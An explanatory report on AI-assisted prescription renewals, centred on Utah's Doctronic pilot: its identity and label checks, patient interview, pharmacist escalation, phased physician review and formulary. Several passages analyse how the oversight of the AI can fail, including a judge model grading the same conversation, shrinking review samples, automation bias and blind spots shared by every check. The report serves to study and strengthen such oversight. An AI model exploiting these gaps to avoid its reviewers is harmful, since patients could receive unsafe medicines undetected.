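# Automated safety screens, pharmacist review and physician escalation in AI-assisted telehealth prescribing

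## How prescriptions are renewed and what each check is meant to catch

In AI-assisted telehealth prescribing, an online medical service uses an AI system to decide whether a patient should receive a prescription medicine. The decision is usually about a renewal, a new authorisation to continue a medicine that a licensed clinician has already prescribed. US state and federal laws limit prescribing to licensed medical professionals (Perrone, 2026, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, Associated Press), so a company needs an exemption for its software to make this decision. Utah has granted several since late 2025 through regulatory mitigation agreements, contracts that each suspend named state rules for one company's AI product for a limited, supervised period.

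Three checks can catch a mistaken decision before it affects the patient. An automated safety screen checks identity, the medicine, interactions, symptoms and history before the service issues a prescription. A pharmacist then reviews the order before supplying the medicine, and can object. The software, the patient or the pharmacist can also escalate a case from the AI to a human doctor. How much these checks protect patients depends on the information available to each, and on whether they tend to fail on the same patients.

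### From the first prescription to the renewal

A doctor or nurse practitioner starts a long-term medicine by writing an order that sets the drug, strength, directions, quantity and number of refills. Each refill lets the pharmacy supply the medicine again without asking anyone. Once the refills run out, the patient needs a renewal, which requires a new decision by a prescriber. News reports and Utah officials often use "refill" for both.

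Surescripts runs a network that links clinics' record systems to pharmacies' dispensing software. Under its technical guide, *RxRenewal*, the pharmacy starts by sending the prescriber a renewal request. The prescriber can approve it, approve it with changes, deny it, replace it with a different order or mark it as pending, and should answer within 48 hours. An approval is itself a prescription that the pharmacy can fill. A colleague may answer for a prescriber who is away. Patients can also ask the clinic directly for a renewal, and some pharmacies still fax their requests.

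A patient who requests more of the same drug may be overdue for a test or need to stop the treatment. *Prescription Renewal Request Reviews by Student Pharmacists in a Family Medicine Clinic* (Prudencio and Kim, 2021) describes a request for 60 tablets of the diabetes medicine metformin, 1,000 mg each, with one to be taken twice a day. The reviewer opens the patient's chart, checks for drug interactions, and looks up kidney and liver results, because the wrong dose can lead to a dangerous build-up of lactic acid. The reviewer then checks haemoglobin A1c, a blood test of longer-term glucose control, to learn whether the medicine is working, and looks for a follow-up appointment. Student pharmacists at this clinic in Hilo, Hawaii, reviewed faxed requests this way for almost two years and made 184 recommendations, including 43 for laboratory tests, 23 for appointments, 8 for stopping the medicine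 and 7 for changing the dose. Prescribers accepted 128 of the 184. The study had no control group, so it can't show how many of the problems prescribers would have found unaided.

Many renewals get less attention than that. *Implementation of an Integrated, Clinical Decision Support Tool* (Matulis, Greenwood and colleagues, 2025) describes Mayo Clinic practices where requests used to reach prescribers without the latest blood pressure, visit date or laboratory results. The team built a display that put these facts beside each request for a blood-pressure medicine, with a pass or fail mark. Of 19,968 requests, 9,256 (46%) had all their monitoring up to date, yet clinicians approved 17,973 (90%). Even if they approved every request that passed, they must also have approved at least 8,717 of the 10,712 that failed, or about four in five. A doctor may sensibly continue a medicine when monitoring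 is overdue and order the missing test. Still, an AI system has to be compared with this ordinary practice, in which review is often quick.

### What the pharmacist has to work with

Prescriptions seldom state the indication, which is the reason for the medicine. Researchers found one on only 7.4% of more than 4 million outpatient prescriptions from a single institution, according to PSNet's *How often do prescribers include indications in drug orders?* (2019). Prescriptions for chronic diseases, which make up most renewals, included one much less often than prescriptions for symptoms such as pain. No US state requires a diagnosis on a prescription, as *Assessing the effect of providing a pharmacist with patient diagnosis* notes, although a 1990 federal law requires pharmacists to make sure that orders are appropriate.

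Pharmacists meet that obligation through prospective drug use review, a check of the patient's drug therapy before each supply. The federal rule, eCFR's *Prospective drug review*, applies to Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. It names seven problems to screen for:

- two or more drugs of the same class whose combined dose is risky or wasteful
- a conflict between a drug and one of the patient's diseases
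- an interaction between drugs
- an incorrect dose
- an incorrect length of treatment
- an allergy
- misuse, which covers taking too little as well as too much

States can go further. Ohio's version, in the Register of Ohio's *Prospective drug utilization review* (2022), covers any prescription and adds interactions with food supplements. For Medicaid patients, the pharmacist must also make a reasonable effort to keep a profile with significant diseases, known allergies and a comprehensive list of medicines. The profile does not have to include laboratory results, so a pharmacist can complete every step of the review without being able to tell that a kidney test is two years overdue. *Physician and Pharmacist Medication Decision-Making in the Time of Electronic Health Records*, which draws on interviews in Ontario, Canada, similarly reports that most community pharmacists had no access to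 test results or the reason for a medicine, and relied on the prescription and the patient's memory.

The other main source is the dispensing record, a history of medicines supplied to a patient, without laboratory results or doctors' notes. Surescripts (2015) listed its routine contents: the patient's and prescriber's details, the pharmacy, the drug and its product code, the quantity, the number of days it should last, the dates the prescription was written and filled, and the refills originally authorised. The data come from pharmacies and from insurers' paid claims, and neither source is complete. Medicines bought over the counter without insurance are missing. According to Surescripts' *Messages Overview*, one query returns up to 300 medicines from the past 12 months. If a source fails to respond, the reply can be incomplete and carry a warning, and the clinician is responsible for verifying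 it.

Some useful arithmetic is possible with so little. The Medicaid rule defines dosage as

daily dose = strength × quantity dispensed ÷ days' supply

so 60 metformin tablets of 1,000 mg that should last 30 days come to 2,000 mg a day. Software can compare that figure with a permitted range, or with the previous fill, and can work out from the dates whether the patient is returning early or late. Whether the patient's kidneys can still clear 2,000 mg a day is a question for a blood test.

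### When software takes the authorising step

In the Utah services, the patient starts the renewal rather than the pharmacy. Semafor's *Utah becomes first US state to test AI prescriptions* (2026) reported that the patient picks a medicine from a list of past prescriptions and answers clinical questions, and the system sends a prescription to the pharmacy if it finds a renewal appropriate. The AI may not start a medicine or change a dose in these renewal pilots, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The order carries the name of a physician employed by the company, who approves it either directly or through a protocol for the AI.

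The clinician who chose the medicine therefore takes no part in the renewal decision, and that clinician's chart may not be consulted either. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists what a full health record can add to a dispensing record: laboratory trends, blood pressure and heart rate, new diagnoses, reactions to earlier drugs, hospital discharge summaries, and notes on a doctor's plans for monitoring. The office still declined to recommend requiring access to a full record. It argued that covering clinicians already approve renewals from a queue with limited review, that telehealth companies have for years renewed medicines for patients they do not know, and that pharmacists in most states may give an emergency supply based on dispensing history alone.

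This is a fair description of ordinary practice, and the Mayo figures support it. It is weaker as a defence of AI renewal because, as the memorandum concedes, information about what has happened since the last visit matters most in chronic disease. An AI renewal also replaces the prescriber's answer, whereas an emergency supply covers the gap while the pharmacist cannot reach the prescriber.

A service can limit what the AI may do with a restricted formulary and hard stops. The formulary, the list of medicines the AI may handle, can leave out drugs that need regular blood tests or that people commonly abuse. A hard stop is a fixed rule that blocks the AI from issuing a prescription regardless of its other conclusions, for example when a patient reports a pregnancy. Both are simple and predictable, but a hard stop works only if the software receives the information that should trigger it.

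The service can also have a doctor review the AI's decisions. In pre-issuance review, the doctor checks the decision before the prescription reaches the pharmacy, in time to prevent a mistake. Retrospective review happens after the prescription has been sent, when the patient may already have the medicine. The usual measure for both is the agreement rate, the share of AI decisions that the reviewing doctor says they would also have made. But a doctor working from the information the AI gathered can make the same mistake as the AI. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reported that some reviewers asked for more information, such as laboratory results.

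### The errors at stake

A missed case is a request that passed the check but should have been refused or sent to a doctor. The table lists each type of error, the facts that would reveal it, and the checks that could use those facts.

| Error | Facts needed | Checks that could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | Name, date of birth and proof of identity, matched to the earlier prescription | Automated screen; pharmacist |
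| Wrong dose | Strength, quantity and days' supply; for some drugs, kidney or liver results | Screen and pharmacist for the arithmetic; doctor with a health record for the rest |
| Interaction | Every medicine the patient takes, with or without a prescription | Screen or pharmacist, if the list is complete |
| New contraindication (a condition that makes the drug unsafe) | Diagnoses, pregnancy and symptoms since the last prescription | Screen, through the patient's answers; pharmacist with a current profile; doctor with a health record |
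| Overdue laboratory test | Date and result of the last test | Doctor with a health record; screen only with a link to one |
| Medicine no longer needed | The reason for the medicine; any decision to stop it | Doctor with a health record; pharmacist, if word of the decision arrived |
| Misuse | Dates and quantities of fills at every pharmacy; the patient's behaviour | Screen and pharmacist for early fills; doctor for the rest |

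The identity check is the easiest of these to turn into a rule. In ordinary electronic prescribing, for instance, Surescripts tells prescribers to deny any renewal request with an incorrect date of birth and send a new prescription. Software is also well suited to checking for drug interactions, provided the patient mentions non-prescription drugs such as painkillers bought at a supermarket.

New contraindications are harder to catch because the patient may not mention them or see their relevance. One of the Utah office's examples is a patient on an antidepressant who has since been diagnosed with bipolar disorder. The diagnosis would not change the dispensing record. A question about bipolar disorder could reveal it, if the screen included one and the patient answered accurately.

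Pharmacies can keep dispensing a medicine after a doctor has stopped it, because the decision often stays in the clinic's files. *CancelRx Case Study* cites a 2003 study in which patients later received 5% of the medicines that were supposed to stop. CancelRx, an electronic cancellation message sent to the pharmacy, is meant to prevent this. *Impact of CancelRx on discontinuation of controlled substance prescriptions* reports that the message took effect at the pharmacy 92.4% of the time in one study and 93% in another. But it deactivates only an existing prescription, so if a telehealth service then sends a new order for the same drug, somebody still has to notice that another clinician had ended the treatment.

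Critics of AI prescribing worry about misuse because a patient who wants a drug can learn which answers will get it prescribed. Utah's pilots exclude controlled substances, which removes the most obvious targets. Patients may still stockpile tablets or stop taking them without saying so, and fill dates can hint at both.

### The harm of saying no

Refusing or delaying a renewal can also harm patients. *Barriers for general practitioners in post-stroke follow-up within a fragmented healthcare system* reports that some doctors in Sweden would not renew a prescription until the patient came for a visit, and that patients went without their medicine until then. Finnish doctors in *How Physicians Renew Electronic Prescriptions in Primary Care* had to weigh the risk of renewing without the necessary monitoring against the risk of leaving the patient without the medicine.

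The Utah office's memorandum cites an estimate that links medication non-adherence to about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. The estimate covers everyone who fails to take a medicine as directed, including people with full bottles at home, and the link may not be causal. It is therefore weak evidence of how many deaths faster renewals would prevent. Still, delaying a renewal can harm a patient by interrupting treatment, so a check can also fail by stopping too many requests. An escalation is overcautious if the doctor who receives the case judges that the AI could have handled it. The main harm is delay, which matters more when the patient has only a few tablets left.

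### Why layers help, and when they do not

In engineering, defence in depth means using several protections against the same accident. It is often pictured as a stack of Swiss cheese slices, where an accident happens only if the holes line up. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025), a paper about methods for keeping advanced AI safe, gives the arithmetic. If ten protections each fail one time in ten, independently, they all fail together one time in ten billion. If they always fail on the same occasions, they all fail together one time in ten.

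People working in medication safety have long used the same reasoning. *Independent Double Checks*, from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, calculates that a second person who detects 95% of errors cuts an error rate of 10% to 0.5%. Detection rates in the studies it lists vary widely with the type of error and the way people check. In one simulation, a double check caught every wrong-vial error, but in another, nurses whose checklist did not prompt them to verify identity caught only 15% of wrong-patient errors.

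Consider an invented telehealth service that receives 10,000 renewal requests, of which 300 are unsuitable. Suppose that the automated screen misses 25% of unsuitable requests, the reviewing doctor 30% and the pharmacist 70%. If the checks miss cases independently, the share that gets past all three is the product of their miss rates:

0.25 × 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.0525

That is about 16 of the 300. Even the pharmacist, who misses most of the remaining errors, removes nearly a third of them.

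If 100 of the 300 depend on facts that are not available to any check, such as a test result in a hospital's files, and the same miss rates hold for the other 200, then all 100 get through, along with 10 or 11 of the rest.

| Unsuitable requests remaining (invented figures) | All misses independent | 100 cases invisible to every check |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 300 | 300 |
| After the screen | 75 | 150 |
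| After the doctor | 22.5 | 115 |
| After the pharmacist | 15.75 | 110.5 |

About 110 patients receive an unsuitable renewal, seven times as many as before. A fourth check that lacked the same facts as the other three could stop at most 10 or 11 of them.

Information that none of the checks can see, so that all of them fail on the same case, is a shared blind spot. Testing each check separately does not reveal its size. In the invented service, the screen on its own would miss 150 of the 300 (50%), the doctor 160 (53%) and the pharmacist 240 (80%). Multiplying those rates predicts 64 unsuitable renewals, far short of 110. The correct calculation uses each check's miss rate among the cases that have already passed the earlier ones:

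P(all miss) = P(screen misses) × P(doctor misses, given that the screen missed) × P(pharmacist misses, given that both missed)

The doctor misses 77% of the unsuitable requests that get past the screen, and the pharmacist misses 96% of those that get past both the screen and the doctor. To measure these rates, a service would have to follow the same unsuitable requests through all three checks.

More checks also mean more false alarms. If each of the three checks wrongly held up 5% of the 9,700 suitable requests, again independently, about 1,380 patients would face an unnecessary delay.

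Checks can also fail together when the facts are available. One cause is automation bias, the tendency of a human reviewer to accept a machine's recommendation without enough scrutiny. *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Prescribe Alone*, an editorial by hospital pharmacists (Zavaleta-Monestel, Castro-Gamboa and Mora-Jiménez, 2026), warns that clinicians under time pressure may not examine the assumptions or missing data behind a tidy, guideline-based output. It adds that a "human in the loop" can be anyone from a person who clicks away an alert to one who makes an independent assessment and has the authority to reject the order. In the invented service with independent misses, if the AI's recommendation to renew doubled the doctor's miss rate to 60%, the final total would also double, from about 16 to about 32.

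Automation bias and shared blind spots need different remedies. To counter automation bias, ISMP advises that two people work separately, neither knowing the other's result. A review does not meet that standard if the doctor opens a case marked "renew" or the pharmacist receives a finished prescription. More time and a blinded review would help with automation bias, but only more information can reduce a shared blind spot. ISMP similarly distinguishes one person's mental slip, which a second person will rarely repeat, from an error with an outside cause, such as an unclear label, which can mislead both.

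*Extended Pharmacist Assessment of Medication Safety for Nursing Home Residents* (Führling and Maas, 2022) gives some idea of how many problems a review can miss when it lacks the patient's diagnoses. In six German nursing homes, a pharmacist first reviewed the treatment of 338 residents from medication data alone and found 114 potential problems. Adding the residents' diagnoses revealed another 69, or 38% of the total. The pharmacist judged 21 of these clinically irrelevant and reported the other 48 to the doctors. The residents had a mean age of 81 and took nearly eight medicines each, so the proportion will not carry over to a younger telehealth patient who wants one blood-pressure tablet renewed. An earlier study of emergency patients in the same region found that medication data alone could identify only 10% of the drug-related problems.

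## The Doctronic pilot in Utah: how the checks are arranged

Doctronic, a New York company that offers an AI health chatbot and video visits with doctors, runs the first of Utah's renewal pilots. Its contract with the state is the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Despite its title, this is the final text, which the office, the company and the state's Division of Professional Licensing signed on 23 and 24 October 2025. The contract runs for 12 months and can be extended once, by up to 12 more.

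Schedule A of the contract suspends the state rules that would otherwise stop software from authorising a renewal. Schedule B sets out the checks, and Schedule C is the formulary of 192 drugs. Doctronic wrote Schedule B as its proposal to the state, and the contract requires the company to follow it unless the office's director amends it in writing. Schedule B specifies the order of the checks exactly but is much less precise about the thresholds that trigger them.

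### From the request to the decision

The patient opens a free account and proves their identity through an outside company that meets IAL2, a US government standard for checking identity remotely. The identity check also stops people from using several accounts to collect extra medication.

Next, the patient photographs an old prescription label or the bottle. Image-recognition software reads the drug, dose and prescribing information, and checks the patient's name on the label against their verified identity. If the software cannot do this, the service declines the request and gives the patient an email address for technical support. No doctor sees the request unless the patient asks for one, so a smudged label could leave a patient without tablets for no medical reason.

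The software then checks Surescripts for the patient's dispensing record. If the record shows a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, the case goes to a clinician licensed in Utah. This trigger is precise enough to work as a fixed rule, and it should catch a dose change that another doctor has sent to a pharmacy. It would not catch a decision to stop the drug, because stopping produces no newer prescription.

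The company's description for patients, Doctronic's *Prescription refills*, differs in some details. The service confirms that the patient is in Utah, verifies identity and conducts the interview. It then checks the prescription history through Surescripts and screens for interactions, allergies and contraindications through First Data Bank, a commercial drug database. The description does not mention a photograph. If the service has dropped that step, it no longer gets the directions printed on the label, such as "one tablet twice a day", which dispensing records do not routinely include.

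The interview is the core of the automated safety screen. Under Schedule B it has eight parts:

- the exact drug, dose, frequency and route
- the condition the drug treats
- whether the drug is working
- new side effects or a changed response to the drug
- interactions with all current medicines and supplements
- recent changes in chronic conditions, new medical events, and whether the patient has had the appropriate laboratory tests
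- allergies
- symptoms related to the drug or the condition

As designed, the review covers more than many renewals get in ordinary practice. For instance, the AI asks why the patient takes the medicine, which pharmacists seldom know. But the patient supplies almost all the answers. A patient can truthfully report having a blood test last month without knowing the result, and someone taking a statin cannot feel whether it is lowering their cholesterol.

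The AI then applies clinical guidelines, which the agreement does not name, and either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or escalates the case. It should escalate when a case falls outside the guidelines, when information conflicts, when the patient's condition suggests a complication from the medicine, or when complexity exceeds "predetermined safety thresholds". Schedule B gives no values for those thresholds, so an outsider cannot work out which answers would send a patient to a doctor. It also limits how many times a patient can renew without seeing a clinician, but does not give the number.

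The strictest limits apply to the drug rather than the patient. The AI may renew only drugs in Schedule C, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's web page on the pilot, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, confirms that hard stops block controlled substances.

### The pharmacist, the patient and a second model

When the AI approves a renewal, the order goes to the patient's chosen pharmacy. Doctronic must identify it to the pharmacist as AI-generated and provide a direct way to contact its physicians. The pharmacist can escalate any of these orders to a Doctronic physician, who has training in the programme but may never have met the patient. That physician can question the patient and ask for tests, but the agreement does not give the physician a fuller medical record to start from.

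Patients can ask for a human doctor at any point, and the service must display this option clearly. The agreement does not state what an escalated request costs. Doctronic charges $4 for an AI renewal and $39 for an ordinary video visit, so a patient who expected to pay the higher price would have a reason not to ask for a doctor.

Doctronic also uses software to monitor the conversations. Schedule B provides for a review of every patient interaction through a method called LLM-as-a-judge, in which one large language model grades the output of another. It also provides for real-time monitoring for statements that depart from medical guidelines, and alerts for dangerous interactions or signs that a patient is getting worse.

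A judge model could detect that the AI skipped the allergy question or did not follow up on a remark about chest pain. But it reads the same conversation, so it cannot account for a kidney result that was never mentioned. The agreement does not specify whether the judge is a different model from the one it grades, or whether a bad grade stops the prescription.

### Three phases of physician review

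Schedule B reduces the doctors' involvement in stages.

| Phase | Patients | Physician review | Measures added |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every AI renewal decision, before the order reaches the pharmacy | Share of requests the AI approves; agreement rate; successful transmission to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every AI renewal decision, retrospectively | How often patients and pharmacists escalate |
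| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month | Patient satisfaction; time from request to transmission |

In Phase Three the company also analyses escalated cases every quarter and reviews the whole system once a year.

Press reports described Phase One differently. *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, in Becker's Hospital Review, followed Politico in reporting that doctors review the first 250 prescriptions in each medication class. *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), an article in Azra Bihorac's newsletter Nonalgorithmic, gave a similar account in November. Schedule C sorts its drugs into nine classes, so on that account doctors would check 2,250 prescriptions before issue. The signed text, however, refers to the first 250 patients "processed through the system" and does not mention classes. Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, reads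 it the same way in her commentary *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026).

Doctors kept approving every request for much longer than 250 patients would suggest. The state's web page reported that the pilot was still in Phase One about three months after launch, and Perrone found the same in July 2026. In October, Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a second-hand account on a Hungarian news site, still described doctors approving every renewal.

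Patients had made 2,317 requests by the end of September, according to Nonalgorithmic, and the AI had completed fewer than 600 of them. That was enough to fill the quota in at most two of the nine classes, so the long Phase One is consistent with the press version. It is equally consistent with the state having decided to keep the company in Phase One past its 250th patient. The contract required review for 250 patients in total, but in practice doctors reviewed everything at least into the summer.

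The total matters because 250 patients cannot reveal much about any one drug. If doctors found no unsafe renewals among n patients, the highest true rate still compatible with that result, at the usual 95% confidence level, would be

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 250 patients, the limit is 1.2%, or 12 unsafe renewals per 1,000. If only 10 of the 250 took a blood thinner, the limit for blood thinners would be 26%. Counting by class would have removed much of that difference, though a class can still contain very different drugs.

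Doctors review an even smaller share of renewals in Phase Three. Suppose the service issues 1,000 renewals a month and five of them are unsafe. If doctors review a random 5%, the chance that their sample includes none of the five is about 0.95^5, or 77%. If they review 10%, it is 59%. Doctors could find a common fault within a month or two at these rates, but would be slow to find a rare and serious one. Doctronic must also report any harm it becomes aware of, but it relies on a patient, doctor or pharmacist to connect the harm with the renewal and tell the company.

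The agreement sets no numerical threshold for any of its benchmarks. It requires Doctronic to report agreement rates separately for approvals and denials, which is useful because an AI can be reliable at one and poor at the other. But the same terms would apply whether a company reached its 250th patient with an agreement rate of 99% or 70%. It is also unclear whether the AI should approve a larger or smaller share of requests, since a higher share could mean better judgement or a looser screen.

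The office can end the contract at any time and for any reason, including poor results, but it has no standard agreed in advance. Two later Utah pilots have stricter terms. August AI, which renews prescriptions, and Expect Fitness, which offers pelvic-floor therapy, need written approval from regulators before they reduce human oversight, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026).

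### Escalation without the medical record

The automated screen uses the patient's identity documents, the label, the dispensing record and the interview, none of which contains a laboratory result or a doctor's note. *When an Algorithm Renews a Prescription* (Jaiswal, Gorijavolu, Hernandez-Boussard and Celi, *JAMA Internal Medicine*, August 2026) centres its criticism on this gap. According to Nonalgorithmic, the paper found nothing in the public materials to show that the system has access to such records, and concluded that rules cannot escalate a case based on data the system does not have.

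The argument is a matter of logic as much as medicine. An escalation rule is a function of the information the AI receives:

decision = f(label, dispensing record, patient's answers)

Two patients with identical inputs get the same decision, even if one has a dangerous level of potassium in the blood. Suppose that 100 patients give the same answers and have the same dispensing history, but hospital files show dangerous potassium levels for three of them. No threshold can separate those three from the rest, so the system either renews all 100 prescriptions and misses three dangerous cases, or escalates all 100, 97 of them unnecessarily.

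A rule can partly make up for missing information by having the AI ask for the date and result of the last test and escalate the case if the patient does not know them. Something like this already happens, as TechTarget lists the need for new laboratory work among the reasons the AI sent cases to doctors. But the rule works only if the designers know which fact to ask for, and it escalates more patients whose results are fine. Someone must still find the missing result after a case is escalated.

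Schedule A also exempts the AI from a telehealth provider's usual duty to create and keep medical records and make them available to the patient. Doctronic must log every decision point for review, so the state can reconstruct what happened. But the patient's next doctor may learn of the renewal only from the patient or the dispensing record.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) took up the question of outside records in its memorandum of 6 May 2026, nearly four months before the *JAMA Internal Medicine* article. It considered three options:

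- Option A, a hard requirement. The AI could renew a prescription only if Doctronic retrieved the patient's health record through a data-sharing network, or if the patient accepted a free telehealth appointment, after which Doctronic would keep its own record.
- Option B, a soft requirement. On the first or second visit, Doctronic would recommend retrieving the record or booking the free appointment. Patients could decline both and still get a renewal, but Doctronic would record their reason.
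- Option C, no change.

The office chose Option B. It objected mainly that Option A would shut out patients without a regular doctor. One estimate puts this group at 22.1% of Utah adults, and national estimates range from 9.7% to about 25%. These figures overstate how many people Option A would exclude, because a patient with no previous record could still take the free appointment. Option A would block only patients who could not or would not provide a record or take the appointment.

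The office gave three reasons for preferring the soft version. First, it argued that the formulary leaves out the drugs for which a health record matters most, and that a doctor reviews every renewal in Phase One. Second, it judged Doctronic's information comparable to what clinicians use when they renew prescriptions in other common ways. Third, it expected the pilot to produce valuable evidence on the safety of AI renewals and on what prevents patients from sharing their records.

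The argument from Phase One is weak because Phase One is temporary. A lasting rule on records has to work in Phase Three, when more than nine in ten renewals get no doctor's review. The case for learning from patients' refusals is better, because nobody knows how many patients would share a record if the service made it easy. But Option B improves the decision only for patients who agree to share. Patients who decline for privacy reasons get the same renewal, based on the same limited information. The argument therefore depends mostly on the formulary.

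### Whether the formulary leaves out drugs that need blood tests

The memorandum, citing the agreement, states that the formulary "explicitly excludes" controlled substances, injectables, short-course antibiotics and drugs requiring routine laboratory monitoring. But the agreement contains no exclusion for laboratory monitoring. Doctronic's public list, the *Utah AI Prescription Refill Formulary*, names controlled substances, injectables and short-course antibiotics as examples of excluded categories and does not mention blood tests.

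Schedule C includes levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone, and sacubitril-valsartan, a treatment for heart failure. Nonalgorithmic points out that both need blood tests for safe use. Doctors set the dose of levothyroxine by measuring thyroid function. For sacubitril-valsartan, they monitor kidney function and potassium, which can reach a dangerous level before the patient feels any symptoms.

The office links laboratory tests to several drugs on Schedule C. In describing what a health record can add, it mentions kidney tests for metformin, liver tests for statins, and thyroid tests. Schedule C includes metformin, five statins and two thyroid medicines. Later in the memorandum, the office proposes a blood test for patients on chlorthalidone, a blood-pressure drug on the list, and current laboratory results for those on certain blood thinners.

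The claim is defensible only in a narrow sense. Schedule C omits drugs such as warfarin, lithium and methotrexate, which need frequent blood tests because the margin between a useful and a harmful dose is small. Leaving them out removes some of the greatest risks. But the office used the claim to argue that requiring a health record would add little for the remaining drugs. The claim is false in the broader sense which that argument needs, because a doctor renewing levothyroxine, metformin or sacubitril-valsartan would have good reason to look up a test result.

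Schedule C includes the painkillers ibuprofen, naproxen, diclofenac and several others, although Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reported that the formulary excludes painkillers. Anti-inflammatory painkillers raise the risk of bleeding in patients on blood thinners, which are also on the formulary.

### One apixaban renewal

Apixaban, a blood thinner that prevents strokes in people with atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat), was one of the drugs that worried doctors most. Alan Smith, the family physician who chairs Utah's medical licensing board, told Perrone that blood thinners become dangerous if a patient has developed a stomach ulcer or another cause of internal bleeding since the last prescription.

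A hypothetical 81-year-old woman takes 5 mg of apixaban twice a day. A recent blood test at her clinic put her creatinine, a marker of kidney function, at 1.6 mg/dL, but nobody has acted on the result. The US label halves the dose for patients with atrial fibrillation who meet at least two of three criteria: an age of 80 or more, a weight of 60 kg or less, and a creatinine of at least 1.5 mg/dL. She meets the age and creatinine criteria. She has also started taking ibuprofen from a supermarket for a sore knee.

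Under the original rules, she passes the identity and label checks. Surescripts shows no newer prescription, since her doctor has not written one, and no ibuprofen, since she bought it without a prescription. The AI then asks about all her medicines. The interaction screen should catch the ibuprofen if she mentions it, but it cannot if she leaves it out because she thinks it is too ordinary to count. She says that she has no side effects and that she had a blood test last month, both true as far as she knows.

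The AI could respond to her age by asking for the creatinine result, but Schedule B does not require this, so it may well renew the full dose for 90 days. The judge model would then find the interview complete and consistent. The pharmacist could notice that an 81-year-old is on the full dose and call someone, but probably could not look up the test result.

What happens next depends on when the patient applies. In Phase One, a doctor who remembered the dosing criteria could hold the order and request the result. In Phase Two, the doctor could do the same, but the patient might already be taking the tablets. In Phase Three, a doctor would have a 5–10% chance of seeing her case.

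The memorandum proposed two additions for apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel. Before each renewal, the AI would put a fixed set of questions about:

- unusual bruising, blood in the stool or urine, coughing up blood, and prolonged bleeding from small injuries
- neurological signs of bleeding in the skull
- newly started drugs that raise the risk, including anti-inflammatory painkillers and aspirin
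- recent or planned invasive procedures

A single yes would be a hard stop and send the case to a doctor. Asking about painkillers also makes the ibuprofen much easier to catch, because patients are more likely to remember it than when they are asked to list all their medicines.

The other addition was a schedule, starting with a first supply that would last 30 days. At about day 90 the patient would have to see a physician, who would reassess her kidney function and whether she still needed the drug. Further physician reviews would follow twice a year. The office also wanted "current laboratory values required on file as a precondition to release".

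The patient's safety depends on how the company reads that last condition. If it covers every supply, Doctronic cannot release even the first 30 days' tablets without a creatinine result. A doctor can then see the figure of 1.6 and halve the dose before the patient takes another tablet from the service. If it applies only from the physician visit onwards, she could take twice the labelled dose for about three months. The proposal also does not define "current". If the condition covers every supply, however, it solves the problem that Jaiswal and colleagues identified, because the missing result would block the renewal.

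The protection is also uneven across the formulary. The proposal names three drugs but omits ticagrelor, another Schedule C drug that prevents clots and raises the risk of bleeding. The office wrote these rules in response to concerns from members of Utah's medical and pharmacy boards. It added safeguards for the drugs those members had singled out, but none for levothyroxine or sacubitril-valsartan.

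### Which proposals the state adopted

The office made proposals for three other types of drug. It wanted to remove flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats but can also provoke dangerous ones. It wanted to bar the AI from renewing short courses of corticosteroids, such as prednisone, in which the dose falls step by step, because each course should treat a particular episode of illness. It also asked for a blood test and an early visit for chlorthalidone, which can disturb the balance of salts in the blood.

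The best evidence of what followed is *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's undated slides for the medical licensing board, which list improvements to the pilot in a few words each.

| Proposal in the May memorandum | Public evidence of adoption |
|---|---|
| Remove flecainide and similar drugs | Yes for flecainide, almost certainly: Perrone reported the removal of a drug for irregular heartbeats |
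| Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel: bleeding questions, 30-day first supply, physician visits, current laboratory results | Unclear: the State of Utah lists "clarification of process on certain drugs", without naming them |
| Corticosteroids: no AI renewal of short tapering courses; for long-term prednisone, a physician visit at day 60 and then every quarter | Unclear, for the same reason |
| Chlorthalidone: blood test within 30 days of the first renewal; physician visit at day 90 | Unclear, for the same reason |
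| Option B: encourage patients to share a health record or book a free appointment | Probably, in some form: the State of Utah lists improved requirements for health records and continuity of care |

Flecainide is the only drug that Schedule C lists for an irregular heartbeat in general, so the identification is probably correct. The number of drugs removed is less certain. The slides mention one, HealthDay two, and Perrone "several". The accounts may refer to different dates, or some may include drugs that reviewers removed before the launch.

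The state has adopted part of this approach for its next renewal pilot. August AI's formulary has about 148 drugs, according to FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, and the company will start with the lower-risk ones. State officials also described better integration with electronic health records. The slides do not show whether a Doctronic patient on apixaban now has to answer the bleeding questions, or whether the service can still renew her prescription without a kidney result.

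## The Doctronic pilot in Utah: what the first nine months of data show

Before the pilot began, Doctronic gave Utah's regulators a comparison of its AI with urgent care doctors. In the company's review of 500 cases, the AI's treatment plan matched the physician's in 99.2%, according to Becker's Hospital Review. The AI and the clinician gave the same top diagnosis in 81%, a figure quoted in Reason's *Utah's AI Prescription Experiment Faces Resistance From the Medical Establishment* (2026).

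An AI's results in urgent care are a poor guide to how well it handles prescription renewals. A patient in urgent care has a new complaint, and the doctor has to find the cause and choose a treatment. A patient seeking a renewal already has a diagnosis and a treatment, and may feel well. The doctor needs to know whether anything has changed that makes the medicine unsafe or unnecessary, and the answer may be in a blood test or a hospital letter.

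The two percentages also suggest that "matched" was an easy standard to meet. The AI and the clinician gave different diagnoses in 95 of 500 cases but different treatment plans in only 4, so the plans matched in at least 91 of the cases where the diagnoses differed. That is plausible in urgent care, where a cold and a mild sinus infection may both call for rest and painkillers. A renewal leaves less room for that kind of agreement, because the decision is only whether the patient gets the drug.

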